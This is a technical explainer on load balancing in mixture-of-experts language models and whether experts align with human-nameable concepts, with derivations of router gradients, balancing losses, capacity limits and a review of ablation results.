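# Load balancing and concept-aligned experts in mixture-of-experts models

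## Experts, routers and what it means for an expert to match a concept

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network in which some layers consist of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and only a few experts process each piece of input. Many of the largest language models use this design. It is attractive because the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned) can grow a great deal while the computation per word stays nearly the same.

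Models that combine specialist networks date from 1991, but the early ones ran every expert on every input, as Li recounts in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues placed a sparse layer of experts inside a language model and ran only four experts for each word, however many there were in total. The largest model in that series had 4,096 experts. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 24% lower than that of models that used the same amount of computation but had no extra experts to choose from. Among the open models that Li compares, Mixtral has 8 experts per layer and runs 2 for each token, while Kimi K2 has 384 and runs 8, using about 33 billion of its trillion parameters at a time.

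### What the layer does to a token

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inside the model each token has a vector, a long list of numbers that successive layers update. When a token's vector $x$ reaches a mixture-of-experts layer with $N$ experts, a small component called the router multiplies it by a learned matrix $W$, which has one row $w_i$ for each expert. The result is one score per expert:

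$$s_i = w_i \cdot x, \qquad i = 1, \dots, N$$

The router keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores and ignores the others. This is top-k routing. Call the chosen set $K$. A softmax (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total) turns the chosen scores into positive weights that add up to one. Each chosen expert $E_i$, itself an ordinary small network with its own parameters, computes an output from $x$, and the layer sums these outputs by weight:

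$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in K} e^{s_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in K} g_i \, E_i(x)$$

The model then adds $y$ to the token's vector and passes the result on.

Suppose a layer has four experts, $k$ is 2, and a token's scores are 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0. Experts 1 and 2 run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Experts 3 and 4 don't process the token, so their parameters get no gradient from it. Some designs apply the softmax to all $N$ scores before selecting, which here would give weights of 0.64 and 0.23. That changes the size of the output but not the choice of experts.

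Because the router is only a matrix multiplication, tokens with similar vectors must receive similar scores, and so tend to go to the same experts. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) proves a bound that implies this. Two tokens with very different vectors can also receive the same scores, which affects what an expert can contain.

An expert's load is the share of tokens it receives. Over a set of $T$ tokens,

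$$f_i = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[\, i \in K_t \,]$$

where $K_t$ is the set of experts chosen for token $t$ and the bracket counts 1 if expert $i$ is among them. Since every token goes to $k$ experts, the loads add up to $k$, and perfectly even use means a load of $k/N$ for each expert. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which runs 4 of 32 experts, that is 12.5%. It is also 12.5% in OLMoE, a smaller open research model that runs 8 of 64.

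Developers usually push loads toward that even value during training, for instance with a balancing loss, which penalizes uneven use. They do this partly to prevent routing collapse, which Shazeer and colleagues observed. In routing collapse, a few favored experts train faster, so the router sends them even more tokens and the rest stay undertrained. Balancing also keeps parallel hardware busy. Experts sit on different processors, and *CRAFT* (2026) explains that the processors holding popular experts make the others wait.

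Neither reason has anything to do with what an expert's tokens mean.

### Units with one meaning and units with several

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a network compute. They would like each part to be monosemantic, meaning that it responds to one concept. In language models, single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

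The leading explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in very small networks. They asked a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more than two. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so the stored features had to share dimensions, and in similar networks some of them formed pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions. The price is interference. If the vector is $h = \sum_i \alpha_i f_i$, where $f_i$ is the unit direction of feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ its strength, then reading off feature $i$ gives

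$$h \cdot f_i = \alpha_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_j \,(f_j \cdot f_i)$$

and the second term is noise from the other features. Rare features are seldom active together, so the noise is usually small and the extra storage is worth having.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this after the fact. It is a separate network, trained on the model's activations, that rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a combination of a few active features out of a very large number:

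$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training rewards a close match between $\hat{x}$ and $x$ and, through a penalty or a hard limit, keeps most entries of $z$ at zero. Bricken and colleagues trained versions with up to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. Researchers hope that each feature comes closer to a single concept than a neuron does, and much of the evidence about experts depends on this. However, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and treat the description of a feature as a hypothesis that needs testing on hard counterexamples. They also warn that one concept can be spread over several features, so an inactive feature does not prove that the concept is absent.

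An expert that stood for one concept would be a much more convenient unit than any of these. A layer of gpt-oss-20b has only 32 experts to label, while a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer has 131,072 features. Experts also come with the model and need no extra training, which is a large part of the case that Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) make for studying whole experts in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They add that labeled experts could make auditing and debugging take less work and allow more targeted changes to a model. Elhage and colleagues saw a safety benefit in having a complete list of the concepts a model represents, because it would help anyone who wants to claim that the model will not behave in certain harmful ways.

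There was also a theoretical reason to expect experts to help. Elhage and colleagues observed that neurons specific to German are no use on French text, and neurons about Harry Potter are no use on scientific papers. A dense network, one without experts, runs them all anyway, so it gains by packing several rare features into each neuron. If a network ran only the neurons it needed for each input, it could give each feature its own neuron with little extra computation. Mixture-of-experts models go some way toward this, so they should have less superposition.

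A year later, much the same research group had come to doubt that architecture alone could prevent polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Their explanation considers one neuron that is either on or off, and four concepts A, B, C and D that are equally common, never occur together, and each call for a different next token.

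- If the neuron fires for A alone, the model predicts perfectly on A and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$.
- If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

The mixed neuron does better, so training favors it.

This argument is about neurons and applies only loosely to experts. An expert is a whole network that can do one thing for A and another for B, so mixing the two harms it less than it harms a neuron that can only be on or off. A router also can't ignore a concept, since it has to send every token somewhere. Both differences seem to make mixed experts more likely.

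### Three meanings of specialization

Papers on mixture-of-experts models use "specialization" for at least three properties, and some of their apparent disagreements come from measuring one property and drawing conclusions about another.

The people who train these models mostly want distinctness, meaning that experts differ from one another. If all the experts in a layer converge on the same function, the extra parameters are wasted. Wang and colleagues point out that developers monitor specialization during training because of this practical concern. They describe one test that removes the most-used experts and measures how much performance drops, since a model full of duplicates would lose little. Distinctness can itself mean more than one thing. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) separates the claim that experts occupy different regions of vector space from the claim that a token's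 chosen experts suit it better than comparable alternatives would. It found no sharp division of space between experts in the six models it examined.

An expert prefers a domain, such as biology or computer code, if that domain makes up a larger share of the expert's tokens than of the layer's tokens overall. This comparison is necessary because any sample of text consists largely of common function words. Herbst and colleagues therefore score each expert by how far its mix departs from the layer's average, with 0 for an expert that receives the average mix. They also compute the score that an expert would get from the same number of randomly drawn tokens, so that a rarely used expert does not look specialized by chance.

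An expert can have a strong preference for a concept that accounts for only a small part of what it does. Suppose that 2% of all tokens are Spanish, and that an expert with a load of 12.5% receives all of them. The expert strongly prefers Spanish, but Spanish makes up only 16% of its tokens. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) raise this objection in *RouterInterp*. They argue that reports of experts for particular languages and tasks show that an expert is involved in a language or task, but not what else it does.

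Interpretability researchers hope for concept alignment. A concept-aligned expert meets two conditions: its tokens share one concept that a person could name, and it receives most of the tokens that have that concept. The Spanish expert meets the second condition but not the first. An expert that received only Spanish tokens, but just a tenth of them, would meet the first but not the second.

How strict this is depends on how narrowly one defines concepts. Medical text might count as one concept or be split into anatomy, diseases and medical procedures. Herbst and colleagues favor narrow concepts and describe experts by tasks such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Lasy and colleagues observe that text contains far more fine-grained categories than any ordinary layer has experts, so most experts must handle several. The open question for them is whether the categories that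 share an expert are similar enough to fit under a broader name or have nothing in common.

Whether an expert matches a concept also depends on whether one looks at the inputs it receives or at how it represents them. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, propose defining a specialized expert by what it represents instead of by balanced load. Such an expert should receive the inputs that contain certain features and represent those features with little interference. They tested this on toy models with artificial data. Lasy and colleagues reply that an expert can represent features cleanly and still receive unrelated inputs. For example, it might have one neuron that responds only to C code and another that responds only to cooking herbs.

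A layer with two experts and four concepts is enough to show distinctness without concept alignment. Let the concepts be C preprocessor directives, spices and herbs, medical conditions, and electronic components, each making up a quarter of the tokens. (The pairings below are real: Lasy and colleagues report one expert that responded to both directives and spices, and another that responded to both medical conditions and components.) Suppose that the tokens of each concept point in their own direction, $a$, $b$, $c$ or $d$, all of length one and at right angles to each other, and that each token goes to one expert. Now give the router these two rows:

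$$w_1 = a + b, \qquad w_2 = c + d$$

A token about herbs scores $b \cdot (a+b) = 1$ for Expert 1 and 0 for Expert 2. A preprocessor directive gets the same scores, although its vector is at right angles to the herb token's. Expert 1 therefore takes code and herbs, and Expert 2 takes illnesses and components.

Nobody could give Expert 1 a sensible name, even though this layer scores very well on the usual measures. The experts share no tokens, each has a load of exactly one half, and removing either would ruin the model's handling of half the text. Both experts also show a domain preference, since directives make up 25% of all tokens but 50% of Expert 1's.

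If we swap herbs and components, then $w_1 = a + d$ and $w_2 = b + c$. Expert 1 now handles code and electronics, which "computing" roughly covers. The loads, the separation and the preference scores do not change, so we cannot use them to distinguish the nameable arrangement from the jumbled one.

With four experts and one direction per row, each expert would hold a single concept and receive a quarter of the load if the four concepts were equally common. In real text, a few tokens are extremely frequent and most are rare, which *CRAFT* identifies as a source of uneven load. The concepts behind the tokens also differ in frequency, so if loads are equal, the experts cannot each hold exactly one whole concept.

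## How balancing losses push experts toward equal use

Developers push for equal loads anyway, usually with a balancing loss. This loss depends on how many tokens each expert receives and on the probabilities the router gives each expert, but not on what an expert's tokens have in common.

### The feedback loop behind routing collapse

Only the experts that process a token learn from it, and the same goes for the router's scores. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, work out how the prediction loss $C$ on one token changes with the score of expert $j$:

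$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} g_j \, \nabla_y C \cdot \big(E_j(x) - y\big) & \text{if } j \in K \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $y$ is the layer's output and $\nabla_y C$ is the direction of change in $y$ that would raise the loss fastest. If moving $y$ toward expert $j$'s output would lower the loss, training raises $j$'s score. An expert outside the chosen set $K$ gets a gradient of zero, so training gives the router no information about whether that expert would have done better.

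If random initialization gives one expert slightly more tokens than the others, that expert trains faster, and its score rises relative to those of the experts chosen alongside it. Since tokens with similar vectors get similar scores, the rise also draws tokens away from other experts, which then fall further behind. Shazeer and colleagues credit a 2013 paper with the same observation. That paper used a hard constraint at the start of training to avoid the problem.

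*A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) reduces the loop to two experts with one score each. At every step the model picks an expert at random, with softmax probabilities at temperature $T$ (a higher temperature makes the choice more random). The chosen expert's score rises by an amount proportional to $a$, and both scores decay at a rate $\gamma$. If the experts are otherwise identical, the gap $y = r_1 - r_2$ between their scores changes on average by

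$$\Delta y = \eta \left( a \tanh\frac{y}{2T} - \gamma y \right)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\tanh(y/2T)$ is the difference between the two loads. For small gaps, $\tanh(y/2T)$ is close to $y/2T$, so a gap grows if $a > 2\gamma T$ and dies out if $a$ is smaller. With $T = \gamma = 1$ and $a = 1$, the experts return to equal use after any disturbance. With $a = 4$, the gap settles near 3.83 in one direction or the other, and one expert gets 98% of the tokens. Early chance decides which expert that is. Tokens have no content in this model, so it can't tell us which concepts a collapsed layer would lose, but it does explain why collapse is self-sustaining once it has set in.

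### The importance and load losses of 2017

Shazeer and colleagues added two terms to the training loss. One acts on an expert's importance, which is the sum of the weights the router gives it over a batch $X$ of training examples:

$$\text{Importance}_i = \sum_{x \in X} G_i(x), \qquad L_{\text{importance}} = w_{\text{importance}} \cdot CV(\text{Importance})^2$$

$G_i(x)$ is expert $i$'s weight on input $x$, or zero if the router didn't choose it. $CV$, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation across experts divided by the mean, so it is zero when all experts have the same importance. The number $w_{\text{importance}}$ is set by hand.

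Equal importance does not guarantee equal load. One expert might receive a few examples with large weights and another many examples with small weights, which would still cause memory and speed problems. But a load is a count, and training by gradient descent can't act on a count directly, since a tiny change in the router usually changes no choices at all. Shazeer and colleagues got around this with random noise. They added noise to the scores before selection and computed the probability that expert $i$ would make the top $k$ if its own noise were drawn again:

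$$P(x,i) = \Phi\!\left( \frac{s_i - \theta_i}{\sigma_i} \right), \qquad \text{Load}_i = \sum_{x \in X} P(x,i), \qquad L_{\text{load}} = w_{\text{load}} \cdot CV(\text{Load})^2$$

In this formula, $s_i$ is the score without noise, $\theta_i$ is the $k$-th highest noisy score among the other experts, $\sigma_i$ is the size of the noise, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Because the probability changes smoothly with the scores, the estimated load has a usable gradient.

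The balancing losses take time to work, and a badly unbalanced start could exhaust a processor's memory before then. Shazeer and colleagues therefore initialized the router's weights to zero, so that noise alone determined the first assignments.

### The GShard and Switch losses

Developers later merged the two terms into one. Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *GShard*, trained a translation model with 600 billion parameters and wanted to minimize the mean of the squared loads. The square runs into the same problem with counts. They kept one factor as the actual load and replaced the other with the average probability that the router gave the expert, which does have a gradient. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, used the same product with a different scale:

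$$L_{\text{bal}} = \alpha \, N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \, P_i, \qquad P_i = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{t,i}$$

- As before, $N$ is the number of experts and $f_i$ is the load of expert $i$, here measured over a batch of $T$ tokens.
- $p_{t,i}$ is the router's probability for expert $i$ on token $t$, from a softmax over all $N$ scores, and $P_i$ is its average over the batch.
- $\alpha$ is the balancing weight, which sets how much the term counts against the prediction loss.

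Switch models send each token to a single expert, so the loads add up to one. For larger $k$, Yoon and colleagues divide the loads by $k$ to keep the sum at one. The rest of this section uses loads scaled this way.

The factor $N$ keeps the scale of the term independent of the number of experts. Under uniform use, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ is $1/N$, so the sum is $1/N$ and the whole term equals $\alpha$. Fedus and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 down to 0.00001 in powers of ten and chose 0.01, which evened out the loads quickly without interfering with the prediction loss. Researchers copied that value for many later models. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) still presents the formula as a standard remedy, but warns that a larger weight can harm the main task.

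### What the loss does to a single token

Since $f_i$ is a count, training treats it as a constant and differentiates only $P_i$. In the words of *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), $f_i$ "serves as a fixed per-step weight". The derivative of a softmax probability $p_i$ with respect to a score $s_j$ is $p_i(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - p_j)$. Substituting this gives the gradient for token $t$ and expert $j$:

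$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{bal}}}{\partial s_{t,j}} = \frac{\alpha N}{T} \sum_{i} f_i \, p_{t,i}\big(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - p_{t,j}\big) = \frac{\alpha N}{T}\; p_{t,j} \Big( f_j - \sum_i f_i \, p_{t,i} \Big)$$

The bracket compares the load of expert $j$ with an average load across experts that is weighted by this token's probabilities. Training lowers the expert's score for the token if its load is above that average and raises the score if its load is below.

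The token in the earlier example had scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0, which give probabilities of 0.64, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03. If the four experts have loads of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the token's weighted average load is 0.48. Without the common factor $\alpha N / T$, the gradients are 0.139 for Expert 1 and −0.090, −0.037 and −0.012 for the others. Training moves each score against its gradient, so Expert 1's score falls and the other three rise. Expert 2's score rises most because the router gave it the highest probability of the three.

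Nothing in this calculation refers to what the token means. A Spanish verb and a closing bracket with the same four scores get exactly the same push. Meaning enters only indirectly, through the probabilities that the router has already learned. These do affect the size of the push. When one expert has load $f_1$ and all the others share a lower load $f_0$, the gradient on the busy expert simplifies to

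$$\frac{\alpha N}{T}\; p_{t,1}\,(1 - p_{t,1})\,(f_1 - f_0)$$

This is largest for a token with a probability of one half. In the example, again leaving out the common factor, it would be 0.150 for such a token and only 0.006 for one that the router assigns to Expert 1 with 99% confidence. The loss therefore acts mostly on borderline tokens. If a busy expert holds a concept whose tokens the router places confidently, the loss puts little direct pressure on those tokens and a lot on tokens at the edge of the concept. But all tokens share the same router row for Expert 1, so a change made for the borderline tokens also alters the scores of the confident ones.

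The gradient also omits the experts' outputs. Yoon and colleagues stress that the loss can therefore move a token to a less busy expert regardless of whether that expert handles it well. They looked for signs of poor assignment in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 128 experts per layer. On correct solutions to mathematics problems, they compared the router's choice of experts with 32 sampled sets of the same size. On the hardest 7% of tokens, the router's choice was the best of the 33 only 0.8% of the time, compared with 3% expected by chance. The best alternative raised the average probability of the correct next token from 40% to 61%, although picking the best of many with hindsight exaggerates the room for improvement. Yoon and colleagues did not train a model without balancing, so these results don't show that the balancing loss caused the poor assignments. The prediction loss only scores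 the experts that ran, so it also doesn't measure whether others would have done better. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that balancing helps neglected experts by giving them more tokens to learn from.

In *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts*, Neitemeier, Li and colleagues (2026) show that the GShard and Switch losses aim at equal loads, using the router's probabilities as a substitute for the loads themselves. They start from the squared distance between actual and equal loads, $\tfrac12 \sum_i (f_i - 1/N)^2$. Its gradient would be $\sum_i (f_i - 1/N)\,\nabla f_i$, but $\nabla f_i$ is zero almost everywhere, so they replace it with $\nabla P_i$. The probabilities add up to one, so the terms with $1/N$ cancel, leaving $\sum_i f_i \nabla P_i$, which is the gradient of the GShard and Switch losses up to a constant. The weakness of this substitute is that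 the router can lower the busy expert's probability on a token from 0.64 to 0.55 without sending the token anywhere else.

Once all loads equal $1/N$, the bracket in the gradient is zero for every token, however confident the router is, so the loss doesn't push the router to spread an individual token's probability over several experts. *LoRA-Mixer* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless argues that balancing losses hinder specialization, based on a proof that the sum of squared average probabilities, a close relative of the Switch loss, is lowest when all the averages are equal. The proof is correct, but equal averages rule out one concept per expert only if the concepts differ in frequency.

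### The effective number of experts

If the average probabilities match the loads, so that $f_i = P_i$, the loss has a simple meaning. Leaving out $\alpha$, it becomes

$$N \sum_{i} P_i^2 = \frac{N}{N_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i P_i^2}$$

The effective number of experts, $N_{\text{eff}}$, equals $N$ when use is uniform and 1 when a single expert gets everything. With shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum of squares is $0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52$. The loss is $4 \times 0.52 = 2.08$, compared with 1 at uniform use. The effective number is $1/0.52 = 1.92$, so the layer is about as concentrated as one that uses two experts equally.

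The squared coefficient of variation that Shazeer and colleagues used differs from this quantity only by a constant. For shares that add up to one, $CV^2 = N \sum_i P_i^2 - 1$, so $N_{\text{eff}} = N/(1 + CV^2)$.

When $f$ and $P$ differ, as they can in practice, the value of the loss is a poor measure of balance. If the router gives all experts nearly equal probabilities on every token, each $P_i$ is close to $1/N$ and the loss is close to 1, even if the same expert always has the highest probability and receives every token. The loss can also drop below 1. Suppose a layer has two experts, and the router gives Expert 1 a probability of 0.51 on 60% of tokens and 0.01 on the other 40%. The loads are 0.6 and 0.4, the average probabilities are 0.31 and 0.69, and the loss is $2 \times (0.6 \times 0.31 + 0.4 \times 0.69) = 0.92$. Fedus and colleagues describe the loss as lowest under uniform routing,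 which is true when $f$ and $P$ match but not in general. The gradient still pushes toward balance here, since it lowers the score of the busier expert.

### A price on unevenness

A balancing loss penalizes uneven use but does not forbid it, whereas capacity limits put a fixed ceiling on the tokens an expert may process. With $\alpha = 0.01$, shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 add $0.01 \times (2.08 - 1) = 0.0108$ to the training loss of that layer, compared with uniform use. The effective penalty is only about half of this, because training differentiates only one of the loss's two factors. Uneven use can persist if the improvement in prediction outweighs this effective penalty. Raising $\alpha$ makes this less common, while at a low enough $\alpha$ the penalty is too weak to stop the feedback loop.

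How strong the balancing loss should be depends on its purpose. Li points out that its two purposes, preventing collapse and keeping processors busy, are not equivalent. Every expert needs enough tokens to learn something useful, but not the same number as every other expert. Processors run most efficiently when the numbers are as close to equal as possible. A developer who cared only about learning could therefore tolerate considerable unevenness, which concepts of different frequency would seem to need.

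### Training without the loss

The oldest ablation (an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributes) supports this distinction. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues trained a recurrent language model, a type that transformers have since replaced, with 256 experts. They varied only the weights of the two losses. The last column below is approximate because it is derived from their coefficients of variation for importance, which they averaged over several batches.

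| Importance weight | Load weight | Perplexity | Busiest expert's load, relative to the mean | Effective number of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 39.8 | 17.80 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 35.7 | 1.37 | 208 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 35.6 | 1.47 | 255 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 35.7 | 1.15 | 244 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 35.6 | 1.14 | 255 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 35.7 | 1.07 | 256 |

Without either loss, the busiest expert received over a quarter of all words, and the layer behaved as if it had about 25 experts. Adding either loss prevented this collapse, which lowered perplexity by about 10%, but further balancing did not improve prediction. The model with an effective number of 208 experts did as well as the one with 256, and increasing the weights of both losses a hundredfold only spread the work more evenly across processors.

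*OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) reports a more extreme collapse in a transformer trained without the balancing loss. In the first layer, the router initially sent every token to the same expert. Over the next few billion tokens it began to use a second one, but the rest remained "dead weights" that took up memory and did almost nothing. The version trained with the balancing loss, at a weight of 0.01, had lower training and validation loss after only a few billion tokens. The training loss in this comparison excludes the balancing term. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the balancing loss for the final model.

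They did so with reservations. They argue that the loss constrains the model by making it use all experts about equally, which could stop experts from specializing in particular kinds of data and may explain why some earlier studies found little specialization. The loss also discourages a model from learning to run some experts more often than others, or even always, and they see merit in allowing this. They call removing the loss an important direction for research.

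I think their experiment leaves this question open. They compared a weight of 0.01 with a weight of zero and tried nothing in between, so the experiment shows that a collapsed model is worse than a balanced one, but not how a moderately uneven model would do. Their finished model counts against the stronger form of the worry, because they trained it with the loss throughout and still found experts with clear preferences for certain domains and vocabulary. Those preferences fall well short of concept alignment.

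Recent ablations suggest that the need for the loss depends on the rest of the design. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) applies expert routing to a form of attention, the part of a model that moves information between tokens. In the basic version, the loss reduced the proportion of dead experts (those receiving less than a tenth of an equal share) from more than 40% to almost none. A variant that adds temporal persistence kept its experts in reasonable use even without the loss. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) restricts the paths that tokens can take through the experts of successive layers. This design reached its best final accuracy on the HellaSwag and ARC-Easy benchmarks without the loss, whereas removing the loss made training more erratic in a comparison model with independent routers.

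*Routing Matters in MoE* (2025) reports a similar case in image generation. It trains an image generator with a contrastive loss that guides routing by the meaning of the tokens and includes a term that pushes experts apart. Adding an ordinary balancing loss made the images slightly worse, raising FID (a measure of how far generated images are from real ones) from 24.44 to 24.98. The paper argues that a balancing loss interferes with the semantic guidance because it regulates token counts and ignores meaning. That explanation fits the gradient derived above, but the difference in FID is small. The contrastive loss also did much of the balancing already, so the result does not show that a model can do without any pressure toward even use.

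In *Mixture of Neuron Experts*, Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2025) run only the quarter of each chosen expert's neurons that respond most strongly, and add a loss of the same form as the Switch loss to even out the use of neurons inside each expert. Their ablation removes this neuron loss but keeps the ordinary loss that balances the experts, so it does not test the effect of balancing experts. In models with 925 million total parameters, the neuron loss raised the average benchmark score from 46.0 to 47.2 with 290 million parameters active per token, but lowered it from 47.5 to 47.1 with 330 million active. In a model with 2.81 billion total parameters, it raised the average from 51.8 to 53.3, but a single benchmark, WNLI, accounts for all of that gain. The benefit of equal use among neurons therefore looks modest and inconsistent.

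Neitemeier and colleagues ran the most recent experiments that vary the strength of balancing, which are more informative than experiments that only remove it. Their models have 7.5 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer, of which 6 run for each token. All the models use a router bias, an adjustment to the selection scores, to prevent collapse, so the experiments measure how balancing gradients affect a model that already uses its experts fairly evenly. After 100 billion tokens of training, adding the GShard loss worsened the average result on six benchmarks from 0.657 to 0.685 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error. It also made the model's attention scores unstable. A version with a capped gradient avoided the instability but scored 0.676, which is still worse than training without the GShard loss.

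They also tested a replacement that adds each expert's load error directly to the gradient of its scores, with the same push for every token. At 500 billion tokens, average accuracy was 48.3% without this push and 50.5% with the weakest version. Accuracy fell to 48.6% and then 48.0% as they strengthened the push, although the loads within each small batch became more balanced. Each setting had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

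## Capacity limits, forced assignment and router biases

A balancing loss evens out load slowly by training the router. Other methods change token assignment directly by capping the number of tokens an expert may process, fixing that number in advance, or adjusting the router's scores just before selection. None requires a loss term, although developers often add one.

### Capacity limits and dropped tokens

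Early mixture-of-experts software reserved a fixed number of places for each expert, so it needed a rule for how many tokens an expert could accept. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the usual one:

$$C = \left\lceil c \cdot \frac{kT}{N} \right\rceil$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the batch, $kT/N$ is an equal share for each of the $N$ experts, and the capacity factor $c$ sets each expert's capacity as a multiple of that share. The brackets mean rounding up.

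In a batch of 8,000 tokens with eight experts, top-1 routing and a capacity factor of 1.25, an equal share is 1,000 tokens, so each expert can process at most 1,250. If one expert handles a concept that covers 37% of the tokens, or 2,960, it processes 1,250 of them and drops the other 1,710, which is more than half. The layer adds nothing to a dropped token's vector, which passes to the next layer unchanged. With top-2 routing, the token's other expert may still have room.

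A rare concept with 80 tokens in the batch fits into an expert of its own, and the limit does not force other tokens into the 1,170 empty places. But if the rare concept shares an expert with the common one, its tokens compete with the common concept's tokens for places. An implementation that fills places in batch order would drop more than half of the rare concept's tokens on average. Batch Priority Routing first gives places to the tokens with the highest router scores. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) found that this improved performance significantly, especially when each token goes to a single expert.

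A capacity limit doesn't train the router to send excess tokens to other experts, because the prediction loss gives no gradient for an expert that didn't process the token. Designs with capacity limits therefore usually keep a balancing loss. With a strong enough balancing loss, Fedus and colleagues typically dropped fewer than 1% of tokens and could use tight limits. Lowering the capacity factor from 2.0 to 1.0 increased training speed from 860 to 1,000 examples per second, while log perplexity worsened only from 1.554 to 1.561.

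Keeping every token in the example would take a capacity factor of 2.96. The eight experts would then have 23,680 places for 8,000 tokens, and about two thirds of the computation would go to empty places. *MegaBlocks* (Gale, Narayanan and colleagues, 2022) removes the need to choose between dropping tokens and wasting computation. It computes the layer as a block-sparse matrix multiplication, which skips the empty blocks of a large matrix, so each expert can take however many tokens arrive. Training ran up to 40% faster than with Tutel, a leading system at the time.

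A dropless layer can send all 2,960 of the common concept's tokens to one expert. That expert's processor then has almost three times the average work while the others wait, so even loads still make better use of the hardware.

### Fixing the number of tokens per expert

Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues (2021), in *BASE Layers*, guaranteed equal loads during training by treating routing as an assignment problem. Each token $t$ goes to one expert $a_t$, and the layer looks for the assignment with the highest total score that gives every expert the same number of tokens:

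$$\max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_{t,a_t} \quad \text{subject to each expert receiving } T/N \text{ tokens}$$

Four tokens and two experts are enough to see which tokens have to move.

| Token | Score for Expert 1 | Score for Expert 2 | Top-1 choice | Equal assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.0 | Expert 1 | Expert 1 |
| B | 2.5 | 1.5 | Expert 1 | Expert 1 |
| C | 2.0 | 1.6 | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
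| D | 0.5 | 1.0 | Expert 2 | Expert 2 |

One token has to leave Expert 1. Moving C lowers the total score by 0.4, compared with 1.0 for B and 2.0 for A, so C moves. In general, the tokens that move are those whose second-choice expert scores almost as high as their first.

In the batch of 8,000 tokens, every expert must now process exactly 1,000. The common concept must be spread across at least three experts, and the 80 tokens of the rare concept must share their expert with 920 others. Equal assignment therefore requires splitting and merging, whereas a capacity limit requires neither if dropping tokens is acceptable.

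Each processor solves the assignment problem only for its own share of the batch. Neighboring tokens usually come from the same text, so a processor that worked on a few whole sequences would have to spread a single topic over all the experts. Lewis and colleagues saw that this could prevent experts from specializing in domains, so they shuffle tokens at random between processors before assignment, which gives each processor a more varied sample to balance.

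When the trained model runs, each token goes to its highest-scoring expert, because a balanced assignment would let later tokens influence the processing of earlier ones. The loads stayed reasonably even, though less even than in models trained with a balancing loss, so the router had apparently learned scores that come close to balance without forced assignment. With equal hardware and training time, the model did about as well as one in the style of Shazeer and colleagues, and better than a Switch model. Lewis and colleagues also found that some experts received recognizable kinds of tokens. One expert's most frequent tokens were possessives such as "his" and "their", and another's were forms of "to be". Experts can therefore show nameable patterns even when training forces them to receive equal numbers of tokens, although a list of an expert's five most frequent tokens doesn't show what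 else it received.

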